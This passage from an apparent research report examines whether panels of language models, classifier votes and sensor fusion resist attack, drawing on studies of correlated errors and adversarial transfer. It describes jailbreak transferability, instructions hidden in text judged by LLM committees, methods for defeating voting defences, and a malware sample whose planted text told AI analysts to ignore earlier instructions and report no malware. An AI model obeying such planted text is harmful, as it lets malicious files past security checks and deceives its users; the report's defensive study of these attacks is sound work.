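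Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search products fetch each page a second time as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the version served to the AI. A panel of language models could similarly compare the pages its members received before comparing their answers. It could also fetch each page once and give every member the same copy, which would stop an attacker from choosing which members to deceive. But anything the attacker had planted in that copy would then reach the whole panel.

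## Do different models fail together?

If every model on a panel reads the same copy of a web page, the panel's safety depends on whether the models fail on the same inputs. Models may share ordinary mistakes, such as misreading the same ambiguous sentence, and they may also share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Researchers have studied shared mistakes for about forty years, starting with conventional programs, but they know much less about shared weaknesses.

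### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming relies on separate programmers making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students had to work separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

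Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students' shared classrooms don't explain the overlap, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one California program failed on all of those too. The California program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure.

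Some of the shared faults came from a poor grasp of geometry. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove the odd, individual slips and leave the common misunderstandings.

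Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that programs fail independently only for this one problem, and had said that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted. The recent experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems fits that conclusion, since voting helped even though the failures overlapped.

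Butler and Finelli, in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software has to be extremely reliable. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together once in 100 million runs if their failures were independent, and checking that would take hundreds of millions of runs.

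### Counting effective votes

Language models make mistakes often enough for researchers to measure the overlap directly. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, turns that overlap into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of members and φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. This correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make errors on the same items. Correlated errors make a group's answers less informative, just as a pollster is likely to learn less from ten neighbours than from ten strangers.

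The formula comes from comparing variances. If one vote has variance σ², the average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k. When every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance of the average rises to (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ). The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have that variance.

As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches a ceiling of 1/φ.

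| Average correlation | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members | 100 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The last row uses a correlation from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges were nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

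A correlation of 0.391 nearly doubles how often two judges are both wrong. Each judge was wrong on about 32% of items, so two judges would both be wrong on about 10% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 19% with this correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with 36.9% when at least one dissented. Unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

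Using models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and averaged 0.39 between judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, excluding one method that gave unstable results.

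These sentence pairs were a hard test, since people often disagreed about them and the most common human answer may not always be right. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they were right 92.7% of the time and were still worth only about two. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six.

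### The same wrong answer

Kohli's correlation counts two errors on the same item as shared even if the judges gave different wrong answers. But in a vote, only matching errors can win a majority for a wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often errors match. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

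Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, the figures are a reason not to rely on the pattern Wei and Liu saw with their altered horse photograph, where the models that were fooled mostly gave different labels.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to agree more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Choosing more accurate models for a panel should therefore reduce mistakes, but the mistakes that remain will probably be more alike.

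Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated.

In a more recent test with current models, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026, *Second Opinions or Echoes?*) had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other humans' scores did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Between them, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied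 set of models, but none both made the reviewers independent and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) also reports a test in which nine models decided whether to accept each paper, based on its reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when the reviews came from AI systems, but on only 5.8% when the reviews came from people. The same models decided in both cases, so the AI reviews seem to have led them to make the same mistakes. All these figures use human judgement as the standard, and the main count of missed weaknesses doesn't credit the AI reviewers for problems that only they noticed.

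Pooling works better when an error is definite and one reviewer is enough to catch it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), various versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together caught 91 of 100 errors planted in papers. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so in this test adding a different model helped more than rerunning the same one.

Agreement can also be a good guide to accuracy on easier tasks. In *ReviewMap* (2026), a panel of three frontier models classified comments from peer reviews. The panel matched the human label on 94.7% of the 430 comments on which the models agreed, and on 57.5% of the other 40.

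### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Models might fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models each get 5% of the questions wrong in the easy half of a test and 55% wrong in the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model is then wrong on 30% of all questions, and both are wrong on about 15%, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test. The correlation between their errors is 0.30, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two halves.

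Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that question difficulty explains most joint failures. Zinner analysed records of 395 models on 27,842 questions and measured how much more often two models failed together than chance would predict. The median was 0.498, where 0 means no more often than chance. Zinner then used a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. After that adjustment, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is close to zero. A new panel of ten models answering 1,500 fresh questions showed a small remaining dependence of 0.068.

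The analysis is a briefing on the website Future Shock, which credits a "Beacon Bot" alongside Zinner. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and the published data are not detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the whole analysis. The analysis deserves less weight than a study that others can check in full, but its argument about difficulty is serious.

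Kohli also adjusted for difficulty and got almost the opposite result. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with finer categories. The two studies used different tasks and models, and they also defined difficulty differently. Kohli counted an item as difficult if people disagreed about it, while Zinner inferred difficulty from the models' answers.

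Suppose people all understand an idiom that nearly every model misreads. Under Kohli's method, the item is easy, so the models' joint failure counts as a correlation between them. Under Zinner's method, the item is hard because most models got it wrong, so the joint failure counts as difficulty. Zinner's result therefore suggests that particular pairs of models have little in common beyond what most models share, but it doesn't rule out blind spots common to language models as a group.

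Voting helps less when models fail together, whichever explanation is right. In the example with easy and hard questions, a majority of three models is wrong 29% of the time, barely better than the 30% for one model. If the errors were independent across the whole test, the majority would be wrong only 22% of the time. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about their programs, arguing that for a system in use, it matters only that versions fail together, not why.

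The best remedy depends on why the models fail together. If a question is hard for every language model, replacing one developer's model with another's won't help much, but asking a person might.

Models can also fail together because they all receive the same bad input. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), a follow-up study, gave eight models damaged records to repair. Sometimes all eight received the same damaged version, and sometimes each got a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was nearly the same, at 59.9% with the same version and 59.2% with separate ones. But all eight models failed on 7.0% of records with the same version, compared with 4.6% with separate ones. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect, so this result is only suggestive, but it illustrates how a test that reports only average accuracy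 could miss an increase in joint failures.

### Why attacks carry over

Attackers can exploit a habit of judgement that different models share. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, and that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores they gave it. Someone who wants a good score may not need a separate trick for each reviewer.

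Similar training helps explain why an attack on one model often works on another. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions and gives each region a label. An attack changes an input so that it crosses a border into a region with a different label. Models trained on the same task with similar data tend to have borders in similar places, so a change that moves an input across one model's border may well move it across another's.

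The models may also rely on the same features of the input, including patterns that predict the label well but that a person would never notice. Altering one of those patterns misleads every model that depends on it. This happened in the earlier example of two simple classifiers when both depended mainly on x₁.

*TREND* (2020) found that attacks on image classifiers transferred much less well between models of different designs, but that different random starting values made no difference. Khan and colleagues could still attack networks of the same design selectively because they searched for changes that would fool some networks and not others. An attacker who doesn't search for such changes will often fool networks of the same design together.

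### Which attacks carry over and which do not

Some attacks hardly transfer between models at all. Altered pictures can fool many image classifiers, and hostile text can fool many language models, but two studies found that hostile pictures did not transfer between models that handle both images and text. To explain this difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that an attack can transfer if it changes the input, but usually does not if it changes the numbers a model uses internally to represent the input.

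Two networks that always give the same output can still respond differently to the same change in their internal numbers. Suppose that network A turns a picture into two internal numbers, 3 and 1, and outputs the first. Network B computes the same two numbers but stores them in the opposite order and outputs the second, so the networks give the same output for any picture. If an attacker alters the picture so that A outputs −1, B will output −1 too. If the attacker instead subtracts 4 from A's first internal number, A again outputs −1, but the same change to B doesn't affect its output, because B ignores its first number.

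Real networks have many more internal numbers, and their arrangements differ in more complicated ways. Gupta and colleagues analysed a simple case in which one network's internal numbers are a random rotation of another's. If each network has H of these numbers, an internal attack on the first affects the second, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as strongly. With 1,000 numbers that is about 2.5%, and half the time the effect is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

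Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Attacks on the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the attacker had not used, but attacks on internal numbers worked much less well on them. In language models, attacks that inserted numbers in place of words mostly failed to transfer between models from different developers. They did transfer between versions of one Llama model with different additional training, because those versions still represented text internally in nearly the same way.

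This may explain the puzzle about hostile pictures. Each of these models has a component called an adapter, which translates pictures into internal numbers in its own way. A hostile picture therefore acts more like a change to internal numbers than a change to a shared input. Gupta and colleagues tested hostile text on 16 models of this kind. They built each attack using two of the models, and its success rate on the others ranged from 0% to 100%.

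Planted text is the more worrying case for a panel of language models, because attacks on words are the kind that can transfer between different models. A panel of several versions of one open model would be a particularly poor defence, because even attacks on a model's internal numbers can carry over between versions.

*Adversarial Confusion Attack* showed that an adversarial image can fool the models the attacker used to create it, even if it fails to transfer to unfamiliar ones. Gupta and colleagues tested only models with adapters, so their explanation may not hold for systems that process images and text together from the start.

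### Mixed committees under attack

The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether diversity protects a panel from hostile text. It covers attacks that hide instructions in the text a language model is judging, or that manipulate its verdict in other ways. These attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against one small judge, Gemma-3-4B, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven judges from different model families. Committees of five to seven judges reduced the success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points.

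The thesis attributes this improvement to the mix of model families. Condorcet's theorem can't explain it, because Gemma-3-4B was wrong more often than right under attack.

However, the other judges may have been stronger. A majority of seven judges can resist an attack even if the other three fall for it. If each of the seven had fallen for 73.8% of the attacks, the majority would have fallen for at least 54%, however the failures overlapped. The committee fell for only 19.3%, so the other judges were much harder to fool with these attacks than Gemma-3-4B was. That could be because the attacks did not suit their model families, or because they were better at resisting attacks in general. The thesis also reports that open models were systematically more vulnerable than commercial ones, which makes the second explanation plausible.

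Attacks transferred between open models up to 62.6% of the time, so using models from different families is not enough protection on its own. A fairer test of diversity would compare a mixed committee with a single-family committee whose members are individually just as hard to fool.

### From ordinary mistakes to attacks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) give the best evidence that designers can at least partly estimate the risk of attack from ordinary tests, which are cheap and harmless. They compared how 20 open models internally represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. They also tried more than 10,000 attacks meant to get round the models' safety training.

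Attacks never transferred poorly between two models that represented ordinary prompts in very similar ways, but some pairs with little similarity still shared weaknesses. Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless questions. Attacks built using an imitator became more effective against the model it had imitated, which is good evidence that similarity causes some of the transfer.

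Research on images supports the same conclusion. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured the similarity of two image classifiers by how well attacks transfer between them. Of the similarity measures compared, this one best predicted how well a pair would work together on an ordinary task. Hsu and colleagues' tests on decision trees also fit this pattern.

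Models that behave very similarly on ordinary inputs are likely to share weaknesses, so designers have good reason not to combine them. Low similarity is much weaker evidence that a combination is safe, because attackers look for unusual inputs. In one of Zinner's experiments, severely conflicting instructions made models fail together 4.3 times as often, which suggests that this kind of pressure can make failures coincide far more than everyday questions do.

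Nobody appears to have measured how closely error correlation on ordinary questions matches error correlation under attack for a panel of current frontier models. Kohli, Kim and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all measured shared errors without an attacker. Angell and colleagues used attacks, but they built them on one model at a time and compared the models' internal representations instead of their ordinary mistakes. A direct study would measure φ for a single panel on ordinary questions and again under attack.

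Even that would not cover an attacker who plans for every model. If an attack fools all the models every time, their errors no longer vary, and φ can't be calculated. Against such an attacker, a designer needs to know how large a change to the input would fool enough models to decide the outcome, which correlation on ordinary questions doesn't measure.

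## Does voting protect a classification pipeline?

A designer can attack a voting system and count the inputs it still classifies correctly to estimate how large a change would swing the vote. Researchers did most of this work between 2017 and 2021 on image classifiers that are now out of date, mostly using tiny images. Their accuracy figures are outdated too, but their methods still apply to any vote whose members an attacker can examine, and recent systems should be tested with them.

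### Why a vote is awkward to attack

White-box attacks, including the selective searches described earlier, usually follow the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects a classifier's output. A vote has no useful gradient, because most small changes to an image don't change any classifier's vote. If three classifiers recognise a stop sign and a small change makes all three slightly less confident, the count is still three to nothing.

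Attackers replace the vote with a smooth score, such as the voting models' total confidence in the right label. According to *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, by Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, this was the only method in use before 2020. Tramèr and colleagues used it to break a vote among networks that do their arithmetic at different levels of precision.

But a smooth score can also mislead the attacker. Suppose there are only two labels, so a classifier votes for the right label whenever its confidence in that label is above 0.5.

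| | A | B | C | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.2 | Right, 3–0 |
| Change X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.6 | Right, 2–1 |
| Change Y | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.8 | Wrong, 1–2 |

An attacker who tries to lower the classifiers' total score will prefer attack X, which ruins one classifier's answer but leaves the majority decision unchanged. Attack Y lowers the total less, but it changes the decision. The vote may therefore still be easy to beat even if an attack on the total fails.

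Devvrit and colleagues developed attacks designed to defeat majority voting. One repeatedly targets the least confident of the members that are still right, until the majority is wrong. Another attacks every possible majority separately and keeps the best result. That means trying only three pairs when there are three members, but 126 groups of five when there are nine.

### Early defences that failed

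In 2017, He and colleagues attacked a defence called feature squeezing, which runs one classifier on three versions of each picture: the original, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. If the outputs differ too much, the system rejects the picture.

He and colleagues got past this check with every picture they tried. They measured each change as the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. For handwritten digits, getting past the check took an average change of 4.76, compared with 1.38 to fool an undefended classifier. One component of the check, reducing the colours, raised the figure to 3.86 on its own. For colour photographs, the change rose from 0.21 to 0.60.

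The altered photographs also produced closer agreement than unaltered ones, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 compared with 0.225. An attacker who accounts for the disagreement alarm when searching for an alteration can make the altered picture look less suspicious than an unaltered one.

Another defence used a general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. It assigned full confidence to a label only if the general classifier and every specialist that covered the label agreed. For each picture, He and colleagues chose a wrong label at random, and they always managed to make all the relevant classifiers agree on it. The average change needed was 2.50, which is 81% more than for a single classifier but still small.

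One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 used error-correcting codes, an idea from telecommunications. Each model learns to answer a different yes-or-no question about the picture, and each label has its own string of answers. The system chooses the label whose string is closest to the models' answers, so a few wrong answers should not change the result. The defence's designers had reported 57% accuracy on colour photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031.

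They had also reported nearly 40% accuracy when the limit was 0.5, which should have been a warning. At that limit, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and no classifier can tell which of ten kinds of object the square used to show. The test attacks must have been failing for some reason other than the system's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that numerical errors in the way the system combined its members' outputs had made the gradient useless. Attacking a simplified version of the calculation cut accuracy to below 20%, and aiming at each wrong label in turn, from several starting points, cut it to below 5%.

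### A modest gain that survived

Devvrit and colleagues tested voting more carefully. They used three networks, all trained on adversarial examples but with different objectives. The table gives accuracy on small colour photographs under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes limited to about 0.03 per pixel. To attack the vote, they aimed AutoAttack at the least confident of the networks that classified the image correctly.

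| System | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Weakest network | 46.9 |
| Middle network | 54.1 |
| Best network | 54.9 |
| All three, adding up scores | 51.9 |
| All three, majority vote | 57.3 |

Adding up the networks' scores was worse than using the best network alone. On the pictures that Devvrit and colleagues made to fool the combined score, the two stronger networks were still right about two thirds of the time, but the weakest often gave a wrong answer a high enough score to outweigh them.

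The vote was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than its best member. If Devvrit and colleagues had attacked only the total score, they would have measured the vote's accuracy as 65.2%, a gain of about 10 points. They also tried an attack that uses only the system's final label, not its gradient. Accuracy under this attack was 62.6% on a sample of pictures, which suggests that the vote's accuracy did not depend on a broken gradient.

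Diversity accounted for part of the gain. Three networks trained in the same way classified 54.9% of the pictures correctly by vote. Replacing one of them with the weakest network, which had a different training objective, raised this to 56.0%, although the new network was about 7 points less accurate than the one it replaced. The best trio from a pool of seven networks scored 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best single network in the pool. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack might lower them.

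### Voting or choosing at random

A system with several classifiers could also use just one at a time, chosen at random. Perdomo and Singer analysed this as a game in which the defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a change to the input, and whatever one side gains the other loses.

The attacker has to be unpredictable too. Suppose the attacker can fool any one of three classifiers, A, B and C, but no two at once. If the attacker always fools A, the defender can use B. If the attacker picks a target at random, the attack works a third of the time, whichever classifier the defender uses.

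The table extends this example and compares random choice with a majority vote. It assumes the attacker can fool any combination of the given size and only wants to stop the right answer from winning.

| Classifiers that one change can fool | Attacker's success against a random choice | Attacker's success against a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

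Voting is safer than choosing one classifier at random if an attacker can fool only one classifier at a time, but less safe if the attacker can fool any two. A designer needs to know which case applies to choose between them.

Perdomo and Singer's attack builds a collection of changes to the input. It starts by giving every classifier equal weight and finding the change that does the most damage. It then gives more weight to the classifiers that change didn't fool and searches again. After many rounds, the attacker picks at random from the changes found.

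They tested this on five ready-made networks, using 100 photographs that all five normally classified correctly. For each photograph, they scored the attack by the accuracy of the network that resisted it best. Attacks on a single network left this accuracy at 99%, because at least one other network nearly always still classified the photograph correctly. Attacking the networks' combined output lowered it to 55%, and the game-based attack lowered it to 24.2%.

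The average accuracy of the five networks fell to 15.1%. Perdomo and Singer didn't test a vote, but this average limits how accurate a majority vote could have been. On average, 0.76 of the five networks were right about each photograph. A majority requires at least three, so the correct label could have had a majority on at most 0.76 ÷ 3, or about 25%, of the photographs.

### Models trained to fail separately

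Perdomo and Singer did not alter the classifiers they studied. In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) tried to create classifiers that an attacker could not fool all at once. They trained several networks together on small colour photographs. During training, they worked out which change to a photograph would most mislead each network, tested the other networks with that change, and penalised any whose errors increased. Each network remained easy to fool, but mostly by attacks designed for it.

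Abdelnabi and Fritz intended each customer to receive one of these networks at random, rather than have the networks vote. Someone who inspected their own copy and learned to fool it could then not fool most other people's copies. The table shows the accuracy of a set of four networks as the attacker obtained more of them. The last column is the average over all four, which is the expected accuracy of a randomly chosen copy.

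| Networks the attacker has | Accuracy of those networks (%) | Accuracy of the others (%) | Average of all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 89–96 | 70 |
| 2 | 0 | 91–97 | 48 |
| 3 | 0–0.1 | 97–98 | 24 |
| 4 | 0–0.1 | – | Under 0.1 |

In sets of three, networks that the attacker did not have were right 95.7% of the time under this attack, compared with 51.1% for networks trained with an earlier method of promoting diversity. The new networks also stayed about 94% accurate on ordinary photographs, whereas hardening networks against attack in the usual way reduced this to about 85%. Some attacks designed to transfer between networks were more effective. One lowered the average accuracy of the other networks in a set of eight to 79%, with large differences between pairs.

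The protection depends on how hard it is to collect all the networks. If every copy is equally likely to contain any of four networks, an attacker has to buy about eight copies on average to get all four. With eight networks, the average is about 22 copies. That might deter a hobbyist, but probably not a criminal group attacking a cheap product. Abdelnabi and Fritz also assumed that the attacker did not have the training data.

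Combining these networks in a vote would lose much of the benefit. A car that used a vote among three of them would have to carry all three, so an attacker could get them all by buying one car.

### Traffic-sign votes under attack

In July 2025, Gao and colleagues published a more recent test of voting, using a three-classifier system for traffic signs. The table shows how it performed on 6,315 German traffic signs under the ten-step attack with a cap of 0.03. A severe error is one that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80.

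| System | Accuracy (%) | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.9 | 539 | 2,053 |
| VGG16 | 56.8 | 195 | 1,522 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 55.5 | 118 | 1,497 |
| Majority vote | 61.7 | 338 | 1,646 |
| Weighted vote | 60.7 | 62 | 1,343 |
| Weighted soft vote | 62.2 | 48 | 1,308 |

Every voting method was more accurate than any single classifier, but the majority vote made severe errors far more often than EfficientNetB0. This is probably partly because Gao and colleagues used AlexNet's answer when all three classifiers disagreed, and AlexNet made the largest number of severe errors of the three. The weighted soft vote, which multiplies each classifier's probabilities by that classifier's weight, made only 48 severe errors.

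However, the votes and the single classifiers may not have been tested on the same pictures. In their first experiment, Gao and colleagues gave EfficientNetB0 a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, so it decides every weighted vote alone, as the identical results for EfficientNetB0 and the weighted vote on unaltered pictures had suggested. If the weights were similar in the attack tests, the two should have matched there as well, but the weighted vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 scored 55.5%.

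The most likely explanation is that the single-classifier test used pictures aimed at EfficientNetB0, while the voting test used pictures aimed at a different classifier, possibly AlexNet, whose results are the same in both tests. If so, part of the apparent benefit of voting came from using pictures aimed at the wrong classifier.

The results with the cap raised to 0.05 support the same conclusion. Each classifier's accuracy fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, but the majority vote's fell only from 61.74% to 61.69%. An attacker trying to beat the vote would probably have used the higher cap to lower its accuracy further. Gao and colleagues describe no attack that takes the voting rule into account, although Devvrit and colleagues had published several such attacks five years earlier.

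On a second set of signs, from Arabic-speaking countries, the same kind of attack left the majority vote at 91.0%, below EfficientNetB0's 92.1%. The weighted soft vote reached 93.1% and made 15 severe errors, compared with 43 for the majority vote.

Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to set weights based on the classifiers' past mistakes. The weights were 0.419 for EfficientNetB0, 0.375 for VGG16 and 0.206 for AlexNet. They judged these weights less effective overall, but the weighted vote did about as well with them under attack, with 60.9% accuracy and 63 severe errors on the German signs. No classifier has more than half of the total weight, so an attacker has to fool at least two to force a wrong label. A test that never targets the vote would not detect this security advantage.

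### Restoring damaged members

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, consider attackers who damage the models themselves. Their 2025 design runs up to three models and reloads one at a time from a safe copy. The reloads run on a timer even if nothing seems wrong, because a compromised model may still work well enough to go undetected.

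The voting rule depends on how many models are still running. With three, at least two must agree. With two, the system skips the decision unless both agree. With only one, the system accepts that model's answer.

Wen and colleagues tested a three-model version in a driving simulator, on eight routes with five runs each. Each run lasted about 30 seconds, and a model became compromised after 8 seconds on average. The car crashed in 33 of the 40 runs without timed reloading, but never crashed with a reload every 3 seconds.

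Reloading works only if it happens often enough to keep up with the attacker. On one route, with five runs at each setting, the car never crashed when it reloaded every 3 seconds. It crashed in one run at 5 seconds, two at 7 seconds and three at 9 seconds. Without timed reloading, it crashed in four.

They also built a mathematical model of slower attacks, based on the error rates of three traffic-sign classifiers. In it, each classifier is compromised after about 25 minutes on average, and the system reloads one every 5 minutes. The table shows the estimated reliability.

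| Number of models | Without timed reloading | With timed reloading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two models appear more reliable than three because the calculation doesn't count it as an error when the two disagree and skip a decision. A system that never answered would therefore be rated perfectly reliable. A car can safely skip one video frame, but an attacker who keeps the two models in disagreement could make it skip many.

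The simulated attacks were also weaker than a real attacker's would be. Wen and colleagues simulated a compromised model by randomly changing its parameters, which doesn't exploit the voting rule. An attacker who controlled two of the three models would make both report the same clear road. In the driving tests, the system also favoured compromised models for reloading, with a probability of two thirds, although a real system might not know which models were compromised. Wen and colleagues also assumed that nobody could attack the voter or the reloading mechanism.

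They list adversarial examples among the threats but did not test any. Reloading wouldn't help against a doctored sign, because a fresh copy of a classifier has the same parameters and makes the same mistake. Swapping in a differently trained classifier might help, for the same reason Abdelnabi and Fritz's random deployment did.

### Screening for malware in stages

A malware filter often checks files in several stages, one after another. It might compare a file with known malware, have a model examine the contents and then run the file in a sealed environment. If every stage checks every file and any stage can block it, a malicious file gets through only when every stage misses it. Suppose three stages miss 10%, 20% and 30% of malicious files, and their misses are independent. Then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, of malicious files get through.

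The filter also raises more false alarms. If the same stages wrongly block 1%, 2% and 3% of harmless files, again independently, the filter blocks about 5.9% of them. To save time and avoid such errors, a designer may let an early stage clear a file without running the later ones. If the first stage can do this, the 10% of malicious files it misses get through, however good the other two stages are.

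Warren He and colleagues tested the stricter arrangement on photographs, using three detectors of adversarial examples, any one of which could flag an image. Fooling the classifier alone took an average change of 0.11. Fooling it and evading all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more, but the changes were still invisible.

The detectors added little to one another because they shared too many weaknesses. Two were trained on examples of attacks, while the third monitored the classifier for unusual internal activity. Attacks designed to evade either of the first two also evaded the third more than 90% of the time. Attacks designed to evade the third evaded the first two only about 20% of the time, so the third detector added the least.

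Malware authors have also started to target AI analysts. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malicious program containing text that instructed any AI model reading it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The program looked like an unfinished prototype, and the trick failed against both models that Check Point tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. If it had worked, it would have deceived only the stage that uses a language model, since a scanner that compares files with known malware doesn't follow instructions. But that would have been enough to get the program through a filter that lets the AI model clear a file on its own.

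## Does sensor fusion contain a deceived sensor?

A car's sensors have less in common than the sign classifiers, which all looked at the same picture, or the stages of a malware filter, which all examine the same file. A camera records colour and texture but can't measure distance directly. LiDAR measures distance precisely but returns a sparse cloud of points with no colour. Radar measures speed and works in fog and rain, but its view of the scene is coarse. A sticker that ruins the camera's picture of a sign barely affects the LiDAR measurements, so an attacker seems to need a separate trick for each sensor.

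*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumption behind using fusion as a defence, which is that some way of combining the data could still give the right answer as long as the attacker leaves one sensor alone. That is true, but engineers have to choose how a car combines its data before they know which sensor an attacker will target.

### Where the data meet

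*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a common version of early fusion, which merges camera and LiDAR data before looking for objects. The system matches each LiDAR point to the camera pixel that shows the same spot and attaches the camera's data for that spot to the point. A single detector then searches the enriched points for cars and people. A related design runs a camera detector first and uses each box it draws to select which LiDAR points to search.

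Other systems merge the data midway through processing. Each sensor has its own neural network, which turns the measurements into learned features, numbers that summarise what is where. Another network combines the two sets of features and uses them to detect objects.

Late fusion matches the results of separate detectors. For example, the system might project a box found by LiDAR into the camera image and treat it and a camera box as the same object if they overlap enough. Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, uses hand-written rules to match results.

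Only late fusion has separate results that can be counted as votes. With one camera and one LiDAR there are only two votes, so no majority can settle a disagreement. The table shows how many sensors an attacker must deceive under three possible rules, assuming the other sensors are right.

| The car believes in an object if | To create a phantom | To hide a real object |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports it | 1 | 2 |
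| both of two sensors report it | 2 | 1 |
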